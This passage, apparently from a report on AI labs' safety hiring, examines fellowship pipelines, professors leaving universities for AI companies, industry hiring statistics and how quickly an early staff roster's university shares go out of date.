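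Fellowships now last four months, and fellows can work in Berkeley, in London or remotely from the US, Britain or Canada. Anthropic does not sponsor visas, so applicants must already have the right to work in one of those countries. MATS can bring a graduate from Melbourne to California, whereas Anthropic's programme draws mostly on people who already live in the three countries. Anthropic does not appear to have published where its fellows studied, so it is again impossible to tell Berkeley and Stanford students from people who came to the Bay Area for the programme, and some remote fellows may not have come there.

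OpenAI's residency is a six-month paid programme for people moving into AI from other fields, such as physics. It trains researchers for the whole company, so residents count as safety staff only after they join an alignment or interpretability team. OpenAI does not seem to have published which universities residents attended or how many went on to safety work.

All three counting rules leave out what these programmes add to the Bay Area's role in hiring. Someone who studied in Melbourne, spent 12 weeks at MATS in Berkeley and then joined Anthropic would count for Melbourne or for no university, but never for UC Berkeley. If many recruits took that route, UC Berkeley's share of safety staff would fall even as the city of Berkeley became more important to hiring.

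About 80% of MATS fellows who apply for a further six months of funding receive it, and many spend that time in London. Google DeepMind and the newer London offices of OpenAI and Anthropic can therefore recruit locally from people trained partly in Berkeley.

### Professors who left in 2026

The labs have also been hiring professors. In 2026 The Atlantic counted at least 22 professors, from universities including Stanford, Berkeley, Harvard, MIT and Carnegie Mellon, who had left or taken leave to work for AI companies. The total covers AI companies generally, so it isn't a count of safety researchers.

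Four moves reported that year show how varied these jobs are. Jewish World Review's *AI poaching* reports that Google and Anthropic hired three economics professors, from Stanford, Chicago and Virginia, to study how AI affects employment. Their research is outside alignment and interpretability. The fourth professor, Ben Levinstein, works on decision theory and the philosophy of AI. Leiter Reports' *Levinstein from Illinois/Urbana to Anthropic (!)* (2026) says he was at Anthropic on leave from the University of Illinois at Urbana-Champaign and planned to leave the university that autumn. He may well do safety work, since Anthropic already employs the philosophers Amanda Askell and Joe Carlsmith to work on the character of its models, but the announcement doesn't describe his job.

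Only one of the four came from a Bay Area university. Four cases are too few to show a trend, but they show that the labs will recruit established academics from far outside the Bay Area, as Anthropic had already done with Samuel Bowman and two Toronto professors.

The Atlantic's count of 22 departures is fairly large by past standards. Michael Gofman and Zhao Jin found that 211 AI professors left North American universities between 2004 and 2018, or about 14 a year, according to the Linux Foundation's *From Campus to Community Part Two*. Of these, 149 took jobs in industry and 62 founded start-ups. But the pace was rising towards the end of that period, and The Atlantic seems to have included other subjects, so the two figures are not directly comparable. One company can also distort a university's total, as when Uber hired about 40 researchers at once from Carnegie Mellon's robotics programme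 in 2015.

### The wider move from universities to industry

Professors are a small part of a much larger movement of AI researchers into industry. Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues (2026), in *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need*, followed 42,000 AI researchers in the US from 2001 to 2021. They linked academic papers to Census Bureau records of each author's employer and earnings, and counted people as AI researchers if they published most often on AI or a closely related topic. The share working in industry rose from 48% in 2001 to 68% in 2019.

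Younger academics led the move to industry. The share of those under 40 leaving each year rose from about 4.4% in 2010 to 6.6% in 2021. Pay is one likely reason. After inflation, the threshold for the top 1% of earners among AI researchers in industry more than tripled to $1.94 million, while the university threshold rose by about 30% to $392,000.

The growth after 2017 came from moves to companies that had at least 1,000 employees and were at least 20 years old. Among researchers under 40, the yearly rate of moves to such companies rose from 2.6% to 3.8%, while the rate for all other firms stayed at 2.6%. OpenAI and Anthropic were far too young to be among the older, larger companies. The data end in 2021, just as Anthropic was starting, and the study's main findings do not cover safety researchers or individual universities. The study is good evidence that universities were losing AI researchers,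 but not of which universities supplied the labs' safety teams.

Akcigit and colleagues compared people who left for industry with similar people who moved between universities. Within three years, those who went to industry were publishing about 65% fewer papers a year. If the same is true of safety researchers, a roster drawn from author lists will miss some of the academics the labs hired, and will miss more as a lab publishes less.

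### Top universities' share of AI hires

The early counts will also be out of date if labs are choosing people from a wider range of universities. In *Hire from these 9 AI-vy League companies, not Ivy League schools* (2024), SignalFire, an investor that tracks technology workers, reported that the share of AI hires from top universities or with doctorates had fallen significantly since 2015. The conference site AI Engineer gives SignalFire's figures for engineers hired by AI start-ups. The last column shows BestHub's data on Anthropic's engineers for comparison.

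| | AI start-up hires, 2015 | AI start-up hires, 2023 | Anthropic's engineers |
|---|---|---|---|
| From top universities | 27% | 15% | 25% from four universities |
| With a PhD | 16% | 7% | 14% |

Stanford, Berkeley, MIT and Carnegie Mellon account for about a quarter of Anthropic's engineers in BestHub's data, assuming that few people studied at two of them. That is more than the 15% of start-up hires in 2023 who came from all the universities SignalFire considers top. Anthropic also has about twice the share of PhDs. The two sources don't contradict each other, because SignalFire describes a change across many companies, while BestHub describes Anthropic at one time. The share of Anthropic's engineers who came from top universities could have fallen since 2021 and still be high.

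The number of engineers hired from top universities can also rise while their share falls. If start-ups had hired 100 engineers in 2015 and 1,000 in 2023, the number from top universities would have grown from 27 to 150. SignalFire uses its data to help its portfolio companies recruit, and in its article it urges employers to look beyond famous universities, so it had some interest in the result. The trend may not have lasted. Fortune (2026) reported in July 2026 that AI start-ups were passing over entry-level applicants in favour of Silicon Valley men with top degrees.

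SignalFire's figures cover all engineers, and safety teams may value doctorates more. Even so, the decline in PhDs fits what MATS reports about its fellows. Both suggest that the doctorate rule, which worked fairly well for DeepMind's early staff, will apply to a shrinking share of the workforce.

### How quickly an early share goes out of date

A university's share of a lab's safety staff today depends on how many of the early staff are still there. If r is the fraction of current staff who were on the early roster, then

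share now = r × share of early staff who stayed + (1 − r) × share of newcomers

Google DeepMind's 2025 safety plan has 30 authors, five of whom were on the early roster, so r, the early staff's share of current staff, is roughly one sixth. If a university had trained 20% of the early staff who stayed and 5% of the newcomers, its share of current staff would be 7.5%. If those percentages were reversed, its share would be 17.5%. The newcomers, who include everyone who arrived through a fellowship, affect the result more because there are five times as many of them.

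Early staff make up an even smaller share of authors at OpenAI. Its 2023 paper on supervising stronger models has 12 authors, only one of whom was on the early roster, so r is about 8%. If that person turned out to have studied at Berkeley, the university's share would rise by 8 percentage points, but the other 92% would still depend on people hired later.
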